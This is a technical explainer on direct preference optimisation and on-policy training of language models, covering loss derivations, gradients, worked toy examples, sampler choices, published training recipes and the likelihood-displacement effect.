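# On-policy preference optimisation and its gradient

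## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the source of the responses

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the other. Developers usually apply it after pre-training on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. Much of its appeal is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. The responses can come from a dataset that stays fixed during training, or the model can write them itself as it learns, which makes the training on-policy. This choice determines which responses enter the data, and it also affects what the gradient of the training objective contains.

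The policy, written π, is the language model being trained. For a prompt x, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (word pieces). The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and the loss discourages the policy from moving far from it. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as preferred (y_w) and the other as rejected (y_l). The labeller may be a person, a reward model (a network that scores responses), a second language model acting as judge, or the policy itself. The formulas apply to each prompt separately, so the notation can omit x.

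### From rewards to the DPO loss

To get from labels to numbers, most work in the field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a reward r(y) and sets the chance that one response beats another to

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1.5 has a chance of about 82%. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves them unchanged.

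In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, developers first fit a reward model to the labels and then look for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses that π generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a brake the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

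This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, note that both parts of J are averages over the policy's own responses, so they can be combined and rearranged as J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆). The term with Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique maximiser. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also states that maximising the regularised reward is equivalent to minimising a single divergence from the optimal policy.

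The trouble is Z, which sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of it by reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula becomes

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z,

and since the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, the Z terms cancel. What remains is the chance of a preference written entirely in terms of the optimal policy. Put the policy in training in the place of the unknown π⋆, and the quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin

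h = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises F = log σ(h), averaged over the pairs; its loss is −F. F is always negative and approaches zero as the margin grows. Computing it takes two log-probabilities from the policy and two from the reference model, with no separate reward model and no sampling. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, implements the core of the loss in four lines of code. He also stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, but the reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is implicit in the policy.

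### The gradient of one pair

Write s(y) for the score of a response, the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the model's parameters. A small step along s(y) makes y more likely. The derivative of log σ(h) with respect to h is σ(−h), and the reference policy is frozen and contributes nothing, so for a fixed pair

∇F = β σ(−h) [s(y_w) − s(y_l)].

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the factor σ(−h) scales the update. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, the margin h is zero and the factor is one half. The factor rises towards one for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly and falls towards zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues tried an update without this factor and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

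Scores obey an identity on which much of the later algebra rests. Since s(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), the average score over the policy's own responses is

Σ π(y) s(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to one, so no step can make all responses more likely at once, and the average score, weighted by how often the policy produces each response, is exactly zero. The same holds for any constant times the score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) use this to derive the gradient of J in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The policy enters J twice, as the source of the responses and inside the logarithm of the KL term, so the product rule produces two terms. The term from the logarithm is −β times the average score, which is zero. The remaining term, from the sampling, multiplies each response's score by r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

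The identity requires the weights to be the current policy's probabilities. The average score is generally not zero for responses from another model, or from the same model a thousand updates earlier.

### Three responses, A, B and C

A toy case makes all this checkable by hand. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, with rewards ln 4.5 for A, ln 4.5 for B and 0 for C (ln 4.5 is about 1.50). Let β be 1 and the reference policy uniform, one third each. The exponentials of the rewards are 4.5, 4.5 and 1, they sum to 10, and the optimal policy is therefore

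π⋆(A) = 0.45, π⋆(B) = 0.45, π⋆(C) = 0.10.

C keeps a tenth of the probability although it is the worst response. Dropping it and splitting its probability evenly between A and B would raise the average reward from 1.35 to 1.50, but the KL penalty would rise from 0.15 to 0.41, so J would fall from 1.20 to 1.10. Putting all the probability on A would lower J to 0.41, because also dropping B increases the penalty without increasing the average reward.

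Under the Bradley-Terry model, A and B beat each other half the time, and either beats C with probability 4.5/5.5, about 82%. The DPO gradient averages to zero at π⋆ because C still wins the other 18%. When A beats C, the margin h is ln 4.5 and the factor σ(−h) is 0.18. When C wins, the margin changes sign and the factor is 0.82. A's more frequent wins therefore have smaller gradients, which exactly offset the larger gradients from C's wins. If a labeller always picked A over C, every update would increase A's margin, and it would grow without bound.

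The score identity is just as easy to verify if the policy has one adjustable number per response (a logit, the log-probability before normalisation). At π⋆ the scores, listed in the order A, B, C, are

s(A) = (0.55, −0.45, −0.10), s(B) = (−0.45, 0.55, −0.10), s(C) = (−0.45, −0.45, 0.90).

The three vectors sum to zero in every position when weighted by 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If each is instead weighted by one third, as if the responses still came from the reference policy, they sum to (−0.12, −0.12, 0.23).

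If the dataset in this example contained only comparisons of A with B, the loss would fix the ratio between their probabilities but leave C's share open, so 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 would fit as well as 0.45, 0.45, 0.10. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding result for its own loss. In its example with three actions, one of which the sampling distribution never produces, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. The textbook equivalence between DPO and RLHF identifies the best policy when the data cover every response that matters.

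### IPO, the squared alternative

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mainly criticise DPO for how it handles the labeller who always picks A. The Bradley-Terry model can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward difference, which outweighs the KL penalty whatever the value of β. Such win rates are very common in real datasets. Even if people prefer one response 80% of the time, a dataset that contains the pair once records a win rate of 100%. They argue that RLHF suffers less because, in practice, the reward model underfits such labels and so never assigns infinite rewards.

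Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the rewards and maximises the plain probability of beating a response from the sampling distribution, again minus β times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed one, so the penalty keeps its grip. The resulting loss is a square,

(log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))²,

which up to a constant factor is (h − ½)², the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints. Its gradient runs along the same direction s(y_w) − s(y_l) as DPO's, but the push stops at a margin of one half and reverses beyond it. With two responses, a uniform reference, β = 1 and a labeller who always prefers the first, IPO settles at a probability of 0.62 for the winner, where DPO heads for 1.

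Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the difference between DPO and IPO on three actions, comparing each pair once. One action won both of its comparisons. Over 18,000 update steps, DPO put all its probability on that action at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularisation was strong. The researchers ran only toy experiments and left language models to future work, but the mechanism does not depend on the problem being small.

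IPO and DPO have different targets even when the labels are plentiful and reflect true preferences. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, IPO's target is roughly 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27, much closer to uniform than DPO's, because A's win rate exceeds C's by only 0.32 against any opponent. So the same β does not apply the same pressure in the two methods. In general, IPO's target also depends on the mix of opponents, so *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the sampling distribution and the reference policy as separate inputs to the solution.

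The notation for β varies between papers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes λ, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* keeps β but calls it an inverse temperature, a term that usually refers to 1/β. It therefore helps to check whether the letter in a given formula multiplies or divides the KL divergence.

### On-policy, online, iterative, offline

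The derivations so far don't specify where the responses should come from. Papers describe the options with four terms, and *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that two of them, online and offline, have no agreed definition.

A preference pair is on-policy if the current policy generated both responses, whereas feedback is online if the labeller judges new responses during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Their algorithm is on-policy because it draws both responses from the current model, and online because a second language model judges those responses during training. Either property can occur without the other. For example, a judge that compares another model's responses during training provides online labels for off-policy pairs.

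Offline training uses responses and labels that are fixed before training begins. In the original DPO recipe, the reference policy writes the responses and the policy starts as a copy of it, so the pairs are on-policy for the first update and slightly stale for every later one. Guo and colleagues distinguish the initial mismatch that arises when another model wrote the dataset from the gradual mismatch that develops as the policy changes. Training on public datasets often involves both. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a tiny Qwen model wrote the rejected ones.

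An iterative method runs in rounds, each of which samples responses, labels them and updates the policy. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the common version, which splits the prompts into K subsets and works through them in turn. For each subset, the policy is frozen while it answers the prompts, a reward model picks the winning and losing responses, and the policy is then trained on those pairs. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative" only for large batches with few policy updates, as opposed to an update after every pair. Within a round, the policy moves away from the one that generated the pairs, as it does with an offline dataset, but for a shorter time. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this arrangement "iterative offline". Its version also replaces the reference policy with the latest policy at each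 round, which is a separate change that the word "iterative" does not imply.

Usage elsewhere is looser. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" for data that the current policy generates, so the term again refers to which model wrote the responses. According to Lambert, developers call a preference dataset on-policy even when only some of its responses come from the model they are training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies even RLHF with fresh samples as a form of offline reinforcement learning, because the reward model was trained only on old labels. Sampling new responses adds no new human judgements, and a frozen reward model may be wrong about the responses that only the updated policy would write.

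*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimisation between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning, and notes that it is still limited by what the model produces. The offline losses can be used online without changes. Guo et al. and Calandriello et al. both sample responses from the current policy and apply a stop-gradient. This treats the responses as fixed data when computing the gradient, although the sampling also depends on the parameters and could be differentiated too.

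## One round of training on the model's own responses

On-policy training needs a list of prompts and a labeller instead of a dataset of pairs. The developer draws a batch of prompts, samples two or more responses to each from the current policy, has the labeller compare them, forms pairs, takes a gradient step on the DPO loss and starts again with the updated policy. With B prompts per batch and n responses per prompt, the loop looks like this:

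```
policy = copy(reference)
repeat:
    loss = 0
    for x in draw_prompts(B):
        ys = sample(policy, x, n)          # no gradient through this line
        labels = labeller(x, ys)
        yw, yl = choose_pair(ys, labels)   # skip x if there is no winner
        h = beta * (logp(policy, yw) - logp(reference, yw)) \
          - beta * (logp(policy, yl) - logp(reference, yl))
        loss = loss - log(sigmoid(h))
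    update(policy, gradient(loss / B))
```

The stop-gradient needs no special code, because sampling returns integer token numbers and gradients can't pass back through them to the parameters. The trainer then runs the policy again over the finished responses to get log-probabilities it can differentiate. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) define the loss with the same convention, applying a stop-gradient operator to the probability of drawing each pair.

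### One prompt with four responses

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy, partway through training, generates four responses to a prompt. A reward model scores each one. The log-probabilities are for whole responses.

| Response | Reward | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −42 | −45 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −38 | −37 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −51 | −52 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −40 | −45 | 5 |

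Pairing the best response with the worst gives a margin of h = 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.2. The margin is negative because training has so far raised the log-probability of response 4 more than that of response 1. F is log σ(−0.2) = −0.80, so the loss is 0.80, and the factor σ(−h) is 0.55. The update puts a weight of +0.055 on the log-probability of response 1 and −0.055 on that of response 4, with the same weight on every token within a response. Responses 2 and 3 do not affect the update, and the rewards affect it only by determining which response wins.

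Responses 2 and 3 also have a margin of −0.2, so using them as the pair instead of responses 1 and 4 would give exactly the same loss and weights. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 has a 92% chance of being preferred to response 4, while response 2 has only a 57% chance of being preferred to response 3.

Soft labels fix this by using p, the labeller's probability that the first response beats the second. The loss becomes −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h), and the weight on s(y₁) − s(y₂) becomes β(p − σ(h)), which is 0.047 for responses 1 and 4 but only 0.012 for responses 2 and 3. The weight reaches zero when σ(h) equals p. For responses 1 and 4, this happens at a margin of 2.5, the difference between their rewards.

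### Choosing the prompts

If all the responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, there is little to learn from comparing them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use this to select prompts in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They sample five responses to each prompt, compute p for every pair from a reward model's scores, and average (p − ½)². This preference variance lies between 0 and 0.25, and for the four responses above it is 0.08. Their example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer every time. A question about how to hack a computer may get either a refusal or instructions, so its variance is high.

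Guo, Li and colleagues also prove that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. The theorem uses the preferences implied by the policy's own margins, and as stated it cannot hold at the first update, because all margins are then zero and so is the variance, yet labelled pairs still move the policy. A similar bound does hold at the start of training if the variance is computed from the labeller's probabilities. The weight β(p − σ(h)) then equals β(p − ½), so the average gradient is at most β times the square root of the labeller's preference variance, times the root-mean-square size of s(y₁) − s(y₂). Their second theorem covers variance estimated with an external reward model, and adds error terms for the disagreement between the reward model and the policy's margins, and for how far the policy has moved since the estimate.

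In their main test, they trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and corrected the win rates for length. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, reached a win rate of 36.2% with the high-variance half, 33.6% with the random half and 32.9% with the low-variance half. Across two models and two prompt sets, the high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. High-variance prompts also did better than prompts chosen for the largest gap between two rewards.

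Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. This reduces the number of human labels needed, but finding that 10% still requires sampling and scoring five responses per prompt. An on-policy loop needs samples anyway, so selecting prompts adds less extra work. However, the ranking of prompts will go out of date as the policy changes.

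### Temperature and the number of responses

Sampling at temperature T raises each of the policy's token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. With T = 0.7, three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 are sampled with probabilities 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. A low temperature avoids labelling rambling text that the model would seldom produce in use, while a high one makes the responses differ more, so there is more to compare. Published settings mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Only T = 1, with no truncation of the choices, samples from π itself, so the score identity holds only approximately at any other temperature.

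Each prompt needs at least two responses. Sampling more improves the winner, because the best of n independent samples falls on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the policy's own quality distribution. That is the 67th percentile for two samples, the 80th for four and the 89th for eight. Generation compute grows in proportion to n, so going from four samples to eight doubles it for a gain of nine percentile points. The loss still uses only two responses per prompt unless the developer forms several pairs.

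### Samplers other than the policy

The two responses need not come from the same distribution. Shi and colleagues studied how fast DPO converges under different samplers, in a setting simple enough for proofs: a short list of responses with one adjustable number each, rewards between 0 and 1, and the exact gradient at every step. They track the gap between the true reward difference of two responses and the policy's margin for them, which is zero for every pair at the optimum.

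If both responses are uniform draws from the list, the gap after T updates is at most 0.588^T, so each update shrinks the bound by a constant factor (linear convergence). Two mixed samplers have bounds of 0.5^(2^T − 1) and 0.611^(2^T − 1), whose exponents roughly double with each update (quadratic convergence). After five updates the three bounds are about 0.07, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly, so its slow rate is not just a weakness of the proof.

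The speed-up comes from compensating for the sigmoid's changing slope. A pair's weight is proportional to p − σ(h). When h is close to the true reward difference, this is roughly the gap between them times the sigmoid's slope at that difference. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens as the rewards move apart, so uniform sampling corrects different pairs at different speeds, and no single learning rate suits them all. Sampling each pair in proportion to one over the slope makes the speeds equal. One well-chosen learning rate then removes the first-order error in a single update, leaving a remainder proportional to the square of the original error.

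The form of such a sampler follows from the formula 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z). The 2 corresponds to uniform pairs, and the exponentials to pairs in which one response is sampled with a bias towards high rewards and the other with a bias towards low ones. The faster of the two samplers needs the true rewards, which are unknown in practice. The practical sampler replaces them with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). With noisy gradients, both are guaranteed only linear convergence down to an error of about the size of the noise, and the practical sampler must also reject some extreme pairs.

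A language model cannot sample uniformly from all possible texts, and nearly all of them would be gibberish. Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the policy. They justify this by proving that the policy's shortfall from the maximum of J is at most the average gap between a response from π⋆ and a response from π, so errors matter mainly on responses that one of these two models would generate.

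Their practical sampler draws some pairs entirely from π. For the other pairs, it draws one response from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates what training has changed so far. It draws the second from a distribution proportional to π^(1/2) π_ref^(1/2), which is halfway back to the reference. Combining the logits of π and π_ref at each token approximates both distributions.

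Shi and colleagues tested this on two prompt sets, with three rounds of training and three random seeds. These are the win rates against the reference policy on held-out prompts:

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from π_ref | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from π | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from π, one from π_ref | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The 7.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to sampling from the reference policy. Compared with ordinary on-policy sampling, the gain is 2.4 points on one prompt set and 0.9 on the other, and the second is smaller than the variation between seeds. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the winners. The tests also only loosely followed the theory. Under the mixture formula, 96% of the Safe-RLHF pairs and 61% of the Iterative-Prompt pairs should come from the two shifted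 distributions, but the runs used 70% and 100%. In the paper's simulations, using those distributions without the mixture gave no stable advantage. The theory explains well why the sampler matters, but the evidence that this sampler beats sampling from the policy is weak.

### Labellers and ties

Ranking four responses takes four calls to a reward model that scores them one at a time, but six calls to a judge that compares every pair. The judge's verdicts may also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. However, a developer can change the criteria a language-model judge applies by rewriting its instructions, without training a reward model. *What Is Missing*, a 2026 paper on deriving ratings from written feedback, gives this as a reason for choosing online DPO. People can also label the responses, but each update then has to wait for their labels.

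A developer needs a rule for handling ties. Dropping the pair wastes two samples but does no harm. Picking a winner at random adds noise, and always picking the first response teaches the policy a false preference. With soft labels, a tie has p = ½ and the weight is β(½ − σ(h)), which pulls the margin h back to zero. The tie then counts as evidence that the two responses should keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy.

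The accuracy of soft labels depends on the accuracy of the labeller's confidence. In their language-model tests, Shi and colleagues multiplied the reward difference by 4 on one prompt set and by 1 on the other before applying the sigmoid. They note that common practice amounts to using an infinite multiplier, which treats the response with the higher reward as certain to win, however small the difference.

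### Which two responses to pair

With more than two responses, the developer can pair two at random or pair the best with the worst. The best and worst differ most in reward, so the label is more likely to be right, although a very high score may be a mistake by the labeller. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) changed one response in the pair at a time to study how much each matters.

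Researchers sorted the available responses to each prompt into five quality levels with a large reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the preferred one from low to best, which raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they instead kept the best response as the preferred one and improved the rejected one from worst to high, the win rate fell only from 36.5% to 33.6%. In another test, they kept the preferred responses identical and reduced the average reward gap from 3.5 to 1.9, which lowered the win rate by 1.4 points. A wider gap therefore helps slightly, but much less than a better preferred response.

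Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. The policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. Changing π_l where π_w is tiny barely affects the result, because the policy gives those responses little probability either way. The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The best and worst of the same four samples are not independent, so the formula is a useful guide to the on-policy loop but is not proven for it.

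They also analysed a half-on-policy loop in which the preferred responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. For small β, its gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a KL penalty. When the preferred responses come from an outside source, sampling the rejected ones adds little. In their experiments, the loop scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning, and 19.0% compared with 18.7% on a second dataset.

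The fully on-policy loop has no outside source of responses, so its winner can never be better than the best response the policy writes. This is the main argument for a larger n. It also suggests that the choice of loser matters less. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Winners can also improve from round to round. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred responses are the reference model's highest-scoring samples in the first stage and the first-stage model's highest-scoring samples in the second. The average reward of the trained policy's responses rose at each stage, including on prompts unlike those in training.

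Some developers also filter the pairs. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes discarding malformed responses and any pair whose responses differ in length by more than 100 words. The filter is used there to build a fixed dataset, but an on-policy loop could apply it after labelling and before computing the loss, which would limit how much the policy can learn from length alone.

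### Batch size

Larger batches average out the noise in the labels and the samples, but they allow fewer updates for the same amount of generation. Guo, Li and colleagues used 32 pairs per update. The number of updates the trainer makes before sampling again matters more for staying on-policy. If it splits the responses to 128 prompts into four updates of 32, only the first update is fully on-policy. Shi and colleagues made many more updates between rounds of sampling, going twice through pairs generated for 10,000 prompts.

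### Trainers and published recipes

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes this loop. According to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the developer supplies prompts and a judge or a reward model, but not both. The defaults are a temperature of 0.9, β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and at most 64 new tokens per response. That limit is far too low for most chat models, so it is one of the first settings to change. An optional penalty lowers the reward of responses that reach the limit without finishing.

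Hugging Face tested the trainer on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The example commands amount to 128 prompts per update on eight GPUs. The trainer raised the smallest model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o mini, from 33.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 62.6%, and the largest model's from 41.5% to 74.2%. The library also has a script for vision-language models, but Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still lists the trainer under "experimental".

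*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on its open-weight models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, gives the most detailed recent recipe for released models. After supervised fine-tuning, Mistral samples two responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each beats the other. Mistral calibrates these probabilities by adjusting the reward model's temperature, then uses them as soft labels. It also rescales the loss to make it less sensitive to β, which otherwise multiplies every weight in the gradient.

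A response that falls into an infinite loop automatically loses the comparison, regardless of its reward model score. The policy can also run tools while it generates, which improved its tool use. For the reasoning models, online DPO comes last, after reinforcement learning. The developers remove the chain of thought from these models' responses so that the reward model scores only the final answer, but the policy's reasoning still affects which answers are compared.

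The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar stage for a vision-language model. The current policy generates the responses, a pairwise reward model compares them, and its win probabilities weight the two sides of the loss. The developers stopped training early, when their evaluation scores levelled off. Both recipes use soft labels, but TRL's trainer offers only the standard DPO and IPO losses, with one chosen and one rejected response, so reproducing either recipe in TRL requires adding the two-sided loss.

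## What the gradient does with a fixed dataset

In the A, B, C example, a dataset of A-against-B comparisons fixed the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses but not the probability of C. Suppose a fixed dataset instead compares only A with C, and A wins 82% of the comparisons. The loss is then lowest when A is 4.5 times as likely as C. The optimal policy, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, satisfies this, but so does a policy with 0.09, 0.89 and 0.02. Both have a margin of ln 4.5 and the same loss, so nothing in the data prevents most of the probability from moving to B. Here B is as good as A, but the loss would be the same if B were the worst of the three. The RLHF objective J does depend on B, and it is 1.20 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second.

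*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves the general version. If a policy minimises the loss, then multiplying its probabilities for all the responses in the data by the same factor, and distributing the remaining probability over other responses in any way, gives another policy that minimises the loss. Ratios do carry over along chains of comparisons, so adding B-against-C pairs would fix all three probabilities in the example.

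### One free logit per response

The solution that training reaches depends on where it starts and how the parameters connect the responses. The simplest policy to analyse has a separate logit for each response. The score s(y) then has an entry of 1 − π(y) for y and −π(u) for every other response u. In the difference s(y_w) − s(y_l), the π terms cancel. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore adds ε = ηβσ(−h) to the logit of the preferred response, subtracts ε from that of the rejected one and leaves the other logits unchanged.

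The probabilities must still sum to one. Rescaling them shifts every log-probability by about ε[π(y_l) − π(y_w)], so for a small step

- log π(u) changes by ε[π(y_l) − π(y_w)] for any third response u,
- log π(y_w) changes by ε[1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)],
- log π(y_l) changes by −ε[1 + π(y_w) − π(y_l)].

A gradient step on a pair lowers the probability of every response outside the pair if the preferred response is already more likely than the rejected one, and raises it otherwise. For example, if A is preferred to C and their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.50, the log-probability of B rises by 0.4ε, although B appears in no pair. A step of any size raises the probability of the preferred response. Starting from the uniform reference, training on pairs in which A is preferred to C ends with probabilities of 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13 for A, B and C, which is another policy with the lowest possible loss.

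If the probability of a preferred response falls in a real model, there must be another cause. One possibility is that the response is rejected in another pair. If A beats C in one pair and B beats A in another, equally weighted updates leave A's logit unchanged, raise B's and lower C's. The log-probability of A then changes by ε[π(C) − π(B)], so A becomes less likely if B is more likely than C. The other possibility is that the responses share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

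### A rule for many pairs

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also gives a one-step theorem for a whole dataset. A gradient step raises the probability of a response if its true win rate, averaged over its opponents in the data, exceeds the win rate that the policy's margins imply, and lowers it if the true rate is below the implied one. For example, A truly beats C 82% of the time, but the reference policy implies 50%, so the probability of A rises until the implied rate reaches 82%. Pan and colleagues compare the same two averages in their own one-step result.

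According to the theorem, training does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This contradicts the free-logit formula because the theorem omits the rescaling that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Rescaling hardly matters for full-length responses because their probabilities are so small (about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a log-probability of −42). The theorem also omits shared parameters, which matter far more. When the researchers took one step on a single pair, the probability of the preferred response rose and that of the rejected one fell, as predicted, but the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also rose noticeably. With a full batch of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely.

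The size of each change is proportional to the gap between the two win rates and to how often the response appears in the data. Good responses that are rare in the dataset are therefore reinforced only weakly, even if the policy greatly underrates them. In a simplified model with a linear policy and Gaussian noise, making one response in each pair the best of K samples curves the loss more sharply than ordinary sampling does while the policy is far from its target, which speeds up learning. Once the policy is close, the loss is flatter than with ordinary sampling. Replacing UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the reference model's own best samples gave a language model only a small gain, with a 52.7% win rate against a model trained on the original data.

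### When preferred responses lose probability

With shared parameters, a step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response u by about

ε s(u)·[s(y_w) − s(y_l)].

The preferred response's log-probability changes by ε[‖s(y_w)‖² − s(y_w)·s(y_l)], so it falls when s(y_w)·s(y_l) exceeds ‖s(y_w)‖². *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition. It requires the two scores to point in similar directions and the rejected response's score to be longer. For example, if s(y_w) = (1, 0) and s(y_l) = (2, 1), the preferred response's log-probability changes by −ε and the rejected one's by −3ε, so both fall while the margin grows by 2ε.

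Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred response's probability never falls by more than the rejected one's, but this is guaranteed only for log-probabilities. In the example, if the preferred response starts at a probability of 0.90 and the rejected one at 0.01, their probabilities fall by 0.90ε and 0.03ε respectively.

Lowering the rejected response's probability is often the easier way to widen the margin. In the A, B, C example, doubling A's probability from 0.45 requires taking 0.45 from the other responses, while halving C's from 0.10 moves only 0.05. With β = 1, either change adds ln 2 to the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, however low the preferred response's probability is. The usual training metrics don't reveal this problem. Preference accuracy counts a pair as correct if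 its margin is positive, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that this can happen while both responses lose probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Their simplest test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

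| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
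| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also No and Never |

Each run contained only one pair, so competing pairs cannot explain the drops. Skipping the initial fine-tuning or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

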